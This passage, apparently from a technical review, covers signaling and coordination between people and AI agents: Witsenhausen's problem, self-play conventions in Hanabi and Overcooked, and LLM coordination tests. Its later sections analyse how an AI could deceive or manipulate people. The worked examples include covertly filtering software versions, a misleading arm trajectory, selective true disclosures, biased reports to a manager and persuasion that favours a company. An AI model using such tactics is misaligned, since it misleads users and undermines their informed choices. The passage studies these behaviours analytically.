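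Software that accounts for the phone could choose a different path, but the tissues are now between two other possible targets, and a path that bends away from one bends toward the other. Pezzulo and colleagues found in a simulation with three targets that the best exaggeration depends on the alternatives. To make a movement to the left target clear, the actor had to exaggerate more, and for longer, when the alternative was the center target than when it was the right one. On a cluttered table, a robot may also leave the object the user has in mind off its list of possible targets. *Legible Shared Autonomy* leaves open how well its method works with many goals, or with objects that lie one behind the other.

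In laboratory tasks with two objects, researchers know exactly what the user wants and what the robot has inferred, so they can score an answer as right or wrong. They can also place the objects so that efficient motion reveals almost nothing about the robot's goal. But this placement makes the benefit of legible motion look larger than it would be where objects are far apart and the direct path already makes the goal clear.

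The tasks were also short. In the experiment with the real arm, each participant moved it for less than two minutes in total. Practice might make deliberate signals less useful, because experienced users could learn to notice small cues in ordinary motion. But it could also make signals more useful. Candidi, Curioni and colleagues (2015), in *Interactional leader-follower sensorimotor communication strategies during repetitive joint actions*, found that human leaders adjusted their signals to their past interactions with a partner, and that signaling improved the pair's later performance.

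## When does a signal become unreadable?

Team theory assumes that the parties agree on their policies before they act. A person using an unfamiliar machine can't do this, unlike an engineer who builds both of Witsenhausen's controllers. Working out the best policy separately isn't enough either. The exact optimum in Witsenhausen's problem has no ordinary formula, and many different staircase policies come almost equally close to it, so two designers could each choose an excellent one and still build controllers that misread each other's signals.

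### What a misreading costs

The following costs for Witsenhausen's standard case, with k = 0.2 and σ = 5, were calculated for this comparison and do not come from published work. The first controller either does nothing or uses a two-level code, moving the state to +5 or −5 according to the sign of x₀. The second controller can use the linear rule and subtract 25y/26, which is best if the first did nothing. It can also assume that the first used the two-level code and subtract +5 or −5 according to the sign of y.

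| First controller | Second controller | Effort | Estimation error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Linear rule | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Moves to ±5 | Assumes ±5 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Moves to ±5 | Linear rule | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.37 |
| Does nothing | Assumes ±5 | 0.00 | 10.88 | 10.88 |
| Moves to ±5 | Assumes seven levels | 0.40 | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Under the linear rule, the remaining error is (x₁ − 25v)/26. The variance of x₁ is 25 whether or not the first controller uses the code, so its effort does not reduce the average squared error, which is (25 + 625)/676, or 0.96, in both cases.

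Acting on a code where there is none causes a much larger error. If the first controller did nothing, the state can be anywhere, but the second controller still subtracts 5 or −5. The average squared error is then 25 + 25 − 10 × 3.91 = 10.9, where 3.91 is the average of x₀ times the sign of y. A state that started at 0.1, for example, ends up about 5 units from zero. The earlier figure of 9.7 for this mistake is for slightly different policies.

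In the last row, both controllers use good codes, but different ones. The second controller assumes levels of 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9 and rounds its reading to the nearest one. When the state is 5, it usually rounds to 6.5, but about 4 percent of the time it rounds to 0.

Given these costs, the two controllers need different levels of confidence to use the two-level code. If the first controller doesn't know how the second will read the state, it should use the code whenever the chance that the second assumes ±5 is above about 4 percent. If the second has to choose between its two rules, it should assume ±5 only when it is at least 91 percent sure that the first is using the code. So if each thinks the other is 50 percent likely to use the code, the first signals, the second reads the state literally, and the cost is 1.37, which is higher than if neither knew about the code.

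The second controller can avoid some of these mistakes by also considering the size of its reading. If the code's levels are ±5, a reading of 12 would require noise of seven standard deviations, so the first controller is almost certainly not using that code.

### The same code, measured from different places

Agreeing on a code may not be enough to make a signal readable. Two robots might agree to leave crates only at every third meter of a corridor, but measure from opposite ends. Grover and Langbort (2011), in *The role of common "context" in signaling*, studied this problem in a version of Witsenhausen's counterexample. The second controller's zero point differs from the first's by an amount r, and the controllers know only that r lies between −a and a. The noise is at most 1 in either direction, the state can start anywhere, and the controllers try to minimize the worst-case cost.

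If the first controller does nothing, the final error again equals the noise, so the worst cost is 1. The shift doesn't matter here because the second controller's reading and target are both relative to its own zero point.

A staircase policy does depend on the shift. The levels have to be 2(1 + a) apart, so that the noise and the shift together can't make the second controller pick the wrong one. The first controller then moves the state by up to 1 + a. The second identifies the right level but knows its position only to within a. The worst cost is therefore at most

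k²(1 + a)² + a²

This is less than 1 when a is below (1 − k²)/(1 + k²), which is about 0.92 for k = 0.2. At that k, a shift of up to 0.5 raises the cost from 0.04 to 0.34.

When a is above 1, no code beats doing nothing. The noise can cancel any shift between −1 and 1, so the second controller gets the same reading for all of them. The state's true distance from zero is different in each case, so no rule can keep the error below 1 in all of them.

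Grover and Langbort also show how the controllers can recover when they play repeatedly with the same shift and learn the total cost after each round. If a is below 1, the first controller subtracts its own effort from the first round's cost, which leaves r². It then knows the size of the shift but not its direction. In the second round it guesses a direction, and if the cost shows that the guess was wrong, it uses the other from then on. For larger shifts, the first controller only needs to learn the remainder of r after whole steps are removed, because a shift of exactly one step puts every level on top of another.

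### Why self-play produces private codes

A convention is a shared but partly arbitrary agreement on what an action means. AI agents often acquire conventions through self-play, in which a learning program practices with copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat experts at chess and Go, but it works less well for cooperation. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why with two example games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if a human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent counts on a perfect partner and expects 8 points, but if the partner makes a mistake, both get 1.

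Even a partner who makes no mistakes may use a different code. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, copies of an agent train together and settle on one of the 1-point levers, but separate training runs settle on different ones. Two strangers who each pick a 1-point lever match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They should both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

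Researchers study the same problem in Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token on a hint that points out all the partner's cards of one color or one number. The team tries to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colors, for at most 25 points, and the third wrong play ends the game. Because tokens are scarce, the choice of hint can convey more than a color or number, such as "play this card now". Carroll and colleagues mention agents that had learned to hint "red" or "yellow" when the partner's newest card was playable, a convention that no person would immediately understand.

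Other-play, the method Hu and colleagues introduced, makes such codes fail during training. It looks for the policy π that maximizes the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabeling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, φ exchanges the colors. If "red" means "play your newest card", the code breaks down when the partner sees red as blue. Some private codes survive, however. One agent trained this way used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colors are exchanged. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends other-play to equivalences beyond relabeling.

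Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and ran out of lives in 45 percent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 percent with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting values, so a high score with such similar partners is weak evidence that an agent will play well with people.

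### Interpreting a partner as if it had acted at random

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) takes a different approach and illustrates it with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to guess earns 0.5. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point.

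"On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, and agents from separate self-play runs learned one or the other. When agents from different runs were paired, they scored 10 about half the time and −10 the rest. Alice can instead remove the wall, which always gives 5. If Bob is going to act on the light, Alice should use it only when the probability p that he shares her code is above 75 percent, because 10p − 10(1 − p) is greater than 5 only when p is greater than 0.75.

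An off-belief learner interprets its partner's past actions as if they were chosen at random, but assumes that from now on both will follow the policy it is learning. Bob therefore ignores the light, since a light switched on at random reveals nothing about the pet. Alice learns to remove the wall instead, giving up some reward, because this reveals the pet whatever her reason for doing it. Legible motion has a similar advantage over a private code, since it relies on what people already expect of efficient movement.

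Hu and colleagues proved that the method has exactly one solution for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Separate training runs should therefore reach the same policy, apart from training errors. Designers can then repeat the process. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had chosen them, so it may infer that a partner who avoids an apparently good move knows a reason to avoid it. Each level adds conventions that another designer could derive independently.

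These are average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column shows scores with a program that learned to imitate people from records of their games.

| Agent | With itself | With agents from separate runs | With the imitation program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

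Playing without any conventions, as level 1 does, lowers the score by about 3 points out of 25. Level 4 recovers almost all of those points and still works well with agents from separate training runs. It is therefore possible for a newcomer to follow a high-scoring policy, at least when the newcomer was trained by the same method.

More recent results with human-like partners are better. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built test partners by training programs to imitate more than 100,000 human games, then training them further while keeping their play close to human play. With these partners, level 4 scored 21.04, an agent trained with a model of human play based on 1,858 games scored 19.41, an other-play agent scored 13.91, and a self-play agent scored 10.16. The test partners scored 22.76 among themselves. But they are programs too,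 and Dizdarević and colleagues leave games with live people to future work.

### What people read into a hint

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how far people go beyond the literal content of hints. For each card played, they calculated the probability that the play would fail given only the hints' literal content and the visible cards. For example, if these leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, and three of them are playable, the play should fail 62.5 percent of the time. If such plays fail less often, the partner's choice of hints must have reflected more about the cards than the hints literally conveyed.

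The researchers took the human pairs' games from an online platform's public records. The games with AI partners came from an older experiment in which 228 people played with three hand-written programs. Outer chose hints for the information they gave, while Intentional and Full chose hints to prompt particular actions from the person.

| Person's partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
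| Another person | 31.4% | 5.3% |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% |

Taken literally, Outer's hints were the most informative, ruling out 39 percent of the remaining possibilities for the person's hand, compared with about 36 percent for the other two. Yet when people played a card right after a hint from Outer, the play failed 31 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent after hints from the others. This is probably because people took a hint to mean "play this card", which was often wrong with Outer.

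In the games, people may also have seen a code in their AI partners' hints where there was none. When people with human partners played a card that no hint had pointed to, they failed 22 percent of the time, compared with the 69 percent expected from the hints' literal information. With AI partners, such plays failed 84 percent of the time, compared with an expected 72 percent. The failure rates alone cannot prove that people saw a false code, and two participants made more than half of the plays with AI partners.

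In a follow-up, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) compared people with off-belief learners at five levels. The difference between predicted and actual failures was 1.6 percentage points at level 1, 21.7 at level 5 and 26.2 for people. Most of the conventions overlap, and on the shared ones people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. The main exception is a hint that points to one card but leads the partner to play another. After color hints of this kind, people failed 61 percentage points less often than predicted, compared with 14 for level 5.

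Adding levels may not be enough to teach an agent such conventions, since the people in these records learned theirs from a community that publishes and teaches them. An agent can also score well without them. Level 5 averaged 24.16 points when paired with itself, compared with 18.52 for the human pairs. Its conventions are effective, but a human player would not know all of them.

### Conventions without hidden cards

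Much of the research with live people uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In the simplified research version, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a plate. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that both players see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty comes from predicting the partner. The players have nothing hidden to signal except their intentions. They still develop conventions, such as which way to walk around a counter.

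In the original experiments, Carroll and colleagues compared self-play agents with an agent that had practiced with a model of human play. The second agent did much better with a simulated person. It also did better with real people in most kitchens, but by a smaller margin. Researchers then began to train agents with many different simulated partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that one such agent helped people in one kitchen score more on average than they did with an expert human partner.

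Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Their agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner will do. In the study, 73 people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. People scored highest with the new agent, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other agents had trained specifically for those kitchens. They also rated it the most adaptable.

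Agents still developed private conventions when only the kitchens varied. In a simpler task, two agents had to go to the same one of two goals. Agents that had practiced in varied settings but only with themselves did well with familiar partners. With unfamiliar partners and new goal positions, they scored about half as much as agents that had also practiced with varied partners.

Overcooked scores are an imperfect measure of whether people understand an agent. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), the agent could do most of the cooking alone, so the team's score stayed steady even if the person was learning. Human pairs had to work out a shared strategy, and their scores rose over time. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested agents with 40 people. It reports that human-AI teams generally scored lower than teams of two AIs, and attributes this to differences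 in people's experience with the game.

### Language models as partners

Language models have read a great deal about how people communicate, but they can still choose codes that their partners misread. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the cat-and-dog game. Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" for the cat. In one game, its partner GPT-5.2 reasoned that "light on" naturally meant the dog, and they lost. Gemini had even written in its reasoning that neither code was better than the other.

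Gemini coordinated well with itself, but most models had no stable code of their own. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5 percent of games, down from about 75 percent. In the other games it switched the light on for both animals, so the light gave its partner no information.

Models that wrote their policies as computer code often relied on alphabetical order, pairing "cat" with whichever light setting they put first. Some put "on" first, while others put "off" first, treating "off" as 0 and "on" as 1. Alphabetical order also varies by language, since the German word for dog (*Hund*) comes before the word for cat (*Katze*).

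More capable models did not reliably do better. A player with an unknown partner should remove the wall, and two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually did. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often with more reasoning, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Language models did better when the words in a game suggested a natural answer. In a game where a player must work out which card a hint refers to, models that chose their moves one at a time matched earlier human scores and used the same strategies as people. They still occasionally made mistakes a person would be unlikely to make.

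These experiments paired models only with other models. Dizdarević and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 5.43 points in Hanabi with human-like partners. Adding a description of the human conventions to its prompt raised the average to 9.91, still less than half of what off-belief learning achieved. Each average comes from only 100 games, and newer models may do better.

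*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested a partner based on a language model with real people in the game Overcooked. The method turns the model's reasoning into a readable tree of rules. The version that predicted the person's behavior and acted on the prediction earned the highest average reward in all five kitchens. For example, when a soup was ready, the AI could predict that the person would deliver it, and start preparing onions for the next one itself.

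### When a private code is worth learning

Hayler and colleagues also gave their models a short set of principles for working with strangers, which told them to avoid any code that an equally good one could replace. With these principles, the models consistently removed the wall, and GPT-5.2's failure rate fell in five of nine games. But in games that gave partners time to develop a convention, the models kept choosing the safe option and never developed one.

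Partners who play together repeatedly can score more by using the light than by taking the safe option of removing the wall. Suppose Alice and Bob play the cat-and-dog game n times and see the score after each round. Removing the wall every time earns 5n points. If they use the light, they score 0 on average in the first round, since they are equally likely to share a code or not. If Bob changes his reading after a failure and Alice keeps her code, they score 10 in every later round, for an average total of 10(n − 1). The two totals are equal after two rounds, and the light is ahead from the third round on.

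This works only if just one of them adapts. If both switch after a failure, their codes still don't match and they lose every round. Grover and Langbort's scheme for small shifts avoids this problem by having only the first controller adjust its levels. A person and an adaptive assistant may have no rule about who adapts, so each could keep adjusting to what the other did last time.

Most tests of human-AI coordination use short games with an unfamiliar partner, which favors policies that a newcomer can follow immediately. Being understood immediately is a reasonable standard for a car that meets a pedestrian. For an assistant that someone uses every day, signals that take an hour to learn could be worth the early mistakes, if those mistakes do little harm and both the person and the assistant can detect them.

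## When does a signal become manipulation?

An assistant that works with the same person every day can learn how that person interprets its actions. It can use this knowledge to make its signals clearer, or to steer the person toward choices they would reject if they understood what it was doing. In both cases, it chooses its actions partly for what the person will infer from them, so the definition of signaling doesn't distinguish help from manipulation.

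Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort existing definitions of manipulation by four features: whether the AI has an incentive to change a person's behavior or beliefs (because the change raises its reward in training), whether it intends the change, whether its influence is covert (the person doesn't know about it), and whether the change harms the person. They find difficulties with all four and don't settle on one definition. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation doesn't require causing a false belief.

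### Why intent is not enough

In a causal diagram, an AI has an incentive to influence a person if a path leads from its action to its reward through something the person does or believes. Assistance games usually have such a path, since the shared reward depends on what the person does. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a program that chooses the order of a student's math exercises would be useless if it had no incentive to change what the student believes.

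Intent is a stricter condition than incentive, because a system can have an incentive and not act on it. In Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system intends a behavior if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects an objective. This excludes accidents, such as a harmful recommendation that a system makes once while trying options at random. But intent can't distinguish manipulation from help, because all signals are intended, unlike cues. A volleyball player who exaggerates a pass, for example, also plans to influence a teammate.

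Another approach classifies influence by the route it takes. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, identified four patterns of reasoning, which Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, describe informally:

- **Direct effect:** an agent's action changes its own payoff without passing through anyone else's decision.
- **Manipulation:** an agent's action changes another agent's payoff, which gives the other agent a reason to do what the first one wants.
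- **Signaling:** an agent knows something that matters to another agent and acts so as to communicate it.
- **Revealing-denying:** an agent lets information reach another agent or blocks it.

Pfeffer and Gal proved that these patterns cover every situation in which an agent cares about its decision, provided all agents ignore distinctions that make no difference to them. The patterns describe how influence works, not whether it is acceptable. A shop that openly offers a discount is manipulating in this sense, because it changes the customer's payoff from buying. A lie follows the same pattern as an honest signal. The AI that hides incompatible software versions combines signaling with revealing-denying, but it isn't manipulating, because hiding a version doesn't change the payoff from installing it.

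### Causing a false belief

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates a formal definition of deception that Ward and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under this definition, a sender deceives a target about a claim if the sender intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the claim, and the sender doesn't believe it.

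The definition bases both belief and intent on behavior. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. Roughly, a sender intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy once that outcome was guaranteed.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A signaler is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaler knows which. It defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this decides whether to attack. The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak signaler or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaler gets 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

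Suppose the opponent attacks only those who retreat. The signaler can always defend, or it can honestly retreat when it is weak:

| | Signaler always defends | Signaler retreats when weak |
|---|---|---|
| Signaler's average payoff | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Opponent's average payoff | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The signaler therefore always defends. When the signaler is weak, it deceives the opponent, who acts as if the signaler were strong. The deception is intentional, because the weak signaler would retreat if the opponent were certain not to attack.

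But the opponent judges the odds correctly. It knows that everyone defends, so it gives a defender a 90 percent chance of being strong. The definition counts it as deceived because it has to choose one action, and that action is wrong in one case out of ten.

The same definition applies to movement. In the earlier example with the tissues and the cup, the arm made its goal clear by bending away from the other object. An arm going to the tissues can instead bend toward the cup, through a point 30 cm ahead and 10 cm to the right, where the same model of the observer assigns the cup a probability of 0.96. This misleading path is 8 percent longer than the direct one, compared with 3 percent for the legible path, because the arm has to come back across the center line. If the arm bends toward the cup in order to change what the observer does, it is deceiving them. An arm that confidently heads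 for the wrong object because its software has misread the user misinforms the user without deceiving them, since the software has the same false belief.

### What changes when the person knows the policy

Emmons and colleagues don't call interference deception, because a person who knows an AI's policy can keep calibrated beliefs even when the AI interferes with what they see. If the AI changes its policy between rounds, the person needs to know the first policy and the rule for changing it. Someone who isn't sure of the policy can still form calibrated beliefs if their expectations about possible policies are calibrated.

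The war game shows that calibration doesn't rule out deception as Ward and colleagues define it. The opponent knows the signaler's policy, has calibrated beliefs and makes the best possible choice, yet the weak signaler still deceives it.

A more practical objection is that real users rarely know an AI's policy. A company may update its assistant every few weeks, and users don't know the rule that determines how each update changes its behavior. Carroll and colleagues point out that even designers don't fully understand what their systems do. Finding out what users know is also hard, because asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

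In the software example, six of ten versions are available, and two of those six are compatible. The AI shows only those two. A user who thinks the list shows every available version is certain that the other eight are unavailable, but four of them are available. A user who knew how the AI filters the list, and that six versions were available, would correctly give each of the other eight a 50 percent chance of being available.

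We can now apply the proposed tests to this AI:

| Test | User knows that the AI filters the list | User thinks the list is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Do the objectives conflict? | No | No |
| Is the influence covert? | No | Yes |
| Does the user have a false belief? | No | Yes, about four versions |
| Does the AI intend to influence the choice? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the user do worse than with the full list? | No | No |

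If the user thinks the list is complete, the AI's behavior can meet all three conditions for deception. The AI hides the four versions to influence the user's choice, it knows they are available, and the user acts as if they were not. If this user learned that one of the hidden versions was available, they might try it. A user who knows the policy wouldn't, because they would infer that the AI had hidden it for being incompatible.

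An AI that fully shares a person's objective can therefore deceive that person and still help them. The false belief does no damage in the example because the game ends after one installation. In practice, a hidden version might become the best choice after the user updates their other software, and the user might never look for it.

The developer can prevent the false belief and keep the benefit by explaining the filter in advance, even if the AI can't send messages during the task. But some interference works only if the person doesn't know about it, even when the assistant has the same objective as they do. In the node example, the assistant made a CPU node look like a GPU node to learn which type the person preferred. If it had told them about the disguise at the time, they would have chosen by brand and revealed nothing about that preference.

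Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they don't. They leave open how much the person has to know. A user might know that an AI filters a list but not how it decides what to hide or how its developer trained it.

Harm is also difficult to define, because it requires a comparison. The filtered list helps the user compared with the full list, but not compared with a full list that labels the compatible versions. For longer-term changes, such as shifts in political views, researchers have tried to estimate how the person would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues note that this estimate involves value judgments, since the person might have become more polarized without the system too. They suggest asking people in advance how they want to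 be influenced, such as how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and asking afterward whether they approve of the change.

### Manipulating someone with true statements

Someone who wants to keep a friend from boarding a plane can tell them about recent crashes. Carroll and colleagues observe that every statement may be true, but the friend may still draw a false conclusion.

*Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) shows that true statements can work against a person even without changing any probabilities. In its first example, adapted here to a person and an AI, the person chooses between two plans and the AI then decides how to carry out the chosen one. Plan L is worth 0 or 2 to the person, and plan R is worth 1 or 3. The person doesn't know what the AI will do, so they compare the worst cases, 0 and 1, and choose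 R. The AI then picks the outcome it prefers, which is worth 3 to the person and 2 to the AI.

Now suppose the AI truthfully commits to the better outcome if the person chooses L. The worst case for L rises to 2, so the person switches to L and gets 2 instead of 3, while the AI gets 3 instead of 2. The AI doesn't mention that it would also have chosen the better outcome under R.

The person has no false belief in the ordinary sense, because they think only that R might turn out badly. But in the behavioral sense used by Ward and colleagues, they believe that R is worth 1, because they act as they would if they had observed that value, and would choose R if they had observed that it was worth 3. Whether this counts as deception depends on how we define belief.

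The AI needs few such statements. Artemov and Prud'homme prove that if the players take turns choosing between two options, with n moves each, one player needs at most n true disclosures to bring about any outcome that disclosures can produce. With ten moves each, the game has about a million possible endings, but ten disclosures are enough. The proof assumes that the other player always compares worst cases. A person who knew that the AI would choose whatever it preferred could predict both outcomes in the example and would stay with R.

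### How conflict limits information

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed how much a sender can tell a receiver when their preferences differ somewhat. Economists call the simplest case cheap talk, because the sender loses nothing by sending a message and the receiver can't check it.

Suppose an AI knows how long a machine needs for maintenance, and any time up to an hour is equally likely. A manager decides how long to stop the machine, and the manager's loss is the square of the error in minutes. The AI wants the stop to be 3 minutes longer than necessary, which is a bias of 0.05 hours. Its loss is the squared difference between the actual stop and the one it wants.

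If the manager believed exact reports, the AI would report 33 minutes for a 30-minute job. If the manager learned to subtract 3 minutes, the AI would add 6, and so on. No policy of exact reporting is stable, but the AI can credibly send a vaguer message:

| The AI's message | Time needed | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|
| "Short" | 0 to 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| "Medium" | 8 to 28 minutes | 18 minutes |
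| "Long" | 28 to 60 minutes | 44 minutes |

The cuts between the messages are at about 0.13 and 0.47 hours. Two conditions determine them, as Dean (2017) derives in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*. The manager's best response to each message is the middle of its interval, and at each cut the AI must be indifferent between the two neighboring messages. For example, when the job needs exactly 8 minutes, the AI wants a stop of 11 minutes, and the manager's responses to "short" and "medium", 4 and 18 minutes, are both 7 minutes away from that. If the job needs slightly more time, the AI does better by saying "medium", and if it needs slightly less, by saying "short", so the AI has no reason to lie.

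Each interval has to be longer than the one before by four times the bias, which is 12 minutes here. A fourth message is impossible because even if the first interval had no length, the other three would need 12 + 24 + 36 = 72 minutes. In general, N messages require 2N(N − 1)b to be less than 1, where b is the bias in hours. A bias of 0.01 allows seven messages, while a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which conveys no information.

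With three messages, the manager's average squared error is 57, compared with 84 for two messages and 300 for none. The AI's average loss is always 9 higher than the manager's because of its 3-minute bias. Exact, honest reports would reduce the manager's loss to zero and the AI's from 66 to 9, but the AI can't make exact reports credible.

Crawford and Sobel show that, under certain assumptions, before the sender learns the state, both parties prefer to use the largest possible number of messages. If they do, the receiver does better when the two parties' preferences are closer. However, the manager and the AI could also get stuck in a worse pattern, in which the manager ignores every message and the AI has no reason to make its messages informative. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies errors in the proof that informative patterns exist and gives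 a new proof of the theorem, which is correct.

### Why a staircase doesn't reveal the motive

The AI's messages turn a continuous quantity into three levels, so its policy is a staircase like the ones in Witsenhausen's problem. In that problem, the two controllers share an objective, and steps help because of noise and the cost of effort. The maintenance example has neither noise nor a cost of effort, and the steps come only from the conflict between objectives.

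Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici (2015) prove in *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* that if the unknown is a single number and the sender has a constant bias, every stable pair of policies is equivalent to one with a staircase, whether or not the distribution is uniform. The receiver's possible choices have to be more than twice the bias apart. Sarıtaş, Furrer and colleagues (2019) show in *On the Number of Bins in Equilibria for Signaling Games* that staircases with infinitely many steps are possible for any bias when the state follows a bell curve, as in Witsenhausen's problem. A large number of steps therefore doesn't prove that the sender and the receiver want the same thing.

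The positions of the cuts are better evidence. If the AI had no bias and the manager's choices were still 4, 18 and 44 minutes, it would switch messages at the midpoints, 11 and 31 minutes. The actual cuts are each 3 minutes lower. To detect this difference, an auditor would need to know both the message and the true time each job needed. The manager sees only three kinds of message, so can't tell whether the AI is simplifying the truth or distorting it.

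The absence of steps doesn't prove good intentions either. The 2015 paper shows that a biased sender can have a stable linear policy when the unknown consists of several numbers. Linear policies can also be stable for a single number if the message passes through Gaussian noise and the sender's penalty grows with signal strength.

### When the first controller wants the second to fail

Witsenhausen's problem becomes simpler if the two controllers have opposite objectives. Başar, in *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, considers a first controller that still wants to save effort but now wants the final error to be large. The second controller still wants it to be small. With the earlier notation, the second minimizes and the first maximizes

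E[−k²u₁² + x₂²]

This game has exactly one saddle point, a pair of linear policies where neither controller can do better by changing only its own policy, even to a nonlinear one. Başar therefore calls the conflicting case "in some sense easier" than the cooperative one.

Solving the equations for the standard values, k = 0.2 and σ = 5, shows that the hostile controller has little effect. It pushes the state about 3.4 percent farther from zero. The second controller subtracts about 96.4 percent of its reading, and the average squared error is 0.964, compared with 0.962 if the hostile controller did nothing.

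A hostile first controller has little influence because the second controller has a safe option. The second controller can subtract its whole reading, which leaves a final error equal to the noise, so its average squared error need never exceed 1. With a cooperative first controller, effort and error together total only 0.167. Most of the damage comes from the missing cooperation, not from active sabotage. An observer would also struggle to tell this hostile controller from one that does nothing.

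### Committing to a disclosure policy

In cheap talk, the sender decides what to say after learning the state. The outcome can be very different if the sender first commits to a policy that the receiver knows. In the maintenance example, the AI would then commit to reporting the exact time. The manager would correct for any known exaggeration, so vagueness could only increase the AI's loss. Sarıtaş and colleagues proved in 2015 that the sender would commit to exact reporting for any constant bias and any distribution of a single number.

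With other preferences, the best policy can hide information. Kamenica and Gentzkow studied this problem in 2011 under the name Bayesian persuasion. Suppose a software company's AI recommends upgrades, and only 20 percent of them are useful to a particular user. The user gains 1 from installing a useful upgrade and loses 1 from installing a useless one. The company wants the user to install everything. If the user knows the AI's policy and installs an upgrade whenever it is at least as likely to be useful as not, the possible policies include these:

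| The AI recommends | Share of upgrades installed | Chance that a recommended upgrade is useful | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every upgrade | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| Only useful upgrades | 20% | 100% | 0.2 |
| Useful upgrades and a quarter of the others | 40% | 50% | 0 |

The third policy is best for the company. It leads the user to install as many useless upgrades as useful ones, even though the user knows the policy and has calibrated beliefs. The user does no better or worse than without the AI. If the user instead trusted every recommendation, the company could recommend every upgrade, and the user's average payoff would fall to −0.6.

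Knowing the policy may not protect people when several of them respond to the same AI. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models two workers, regional managers in its example, who exchange reports through an AI. Each manager knows whether local conditions call for more or less activity, and each privately wants a stronger or weaker response than the firm does. The AI knows a forecast that determines how large the adjustment should be. It tells both managers something about the forecast, passes on their reports unchanged, and leaves the decisions to them.

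A precise forecast can make the reports less honest, as this example shows. Suppose the firm wants an adjustment of size θ, a moderate manager wants θ − 1, and an intense manager wants θ + 1. Each manager puts a weight of 0.75 on reaching their own target and 0.25 on matching their colleague. If the managers believe each other's reports, a manager's reported target shifts the colleague's expected adjustment by a fifth of that target.

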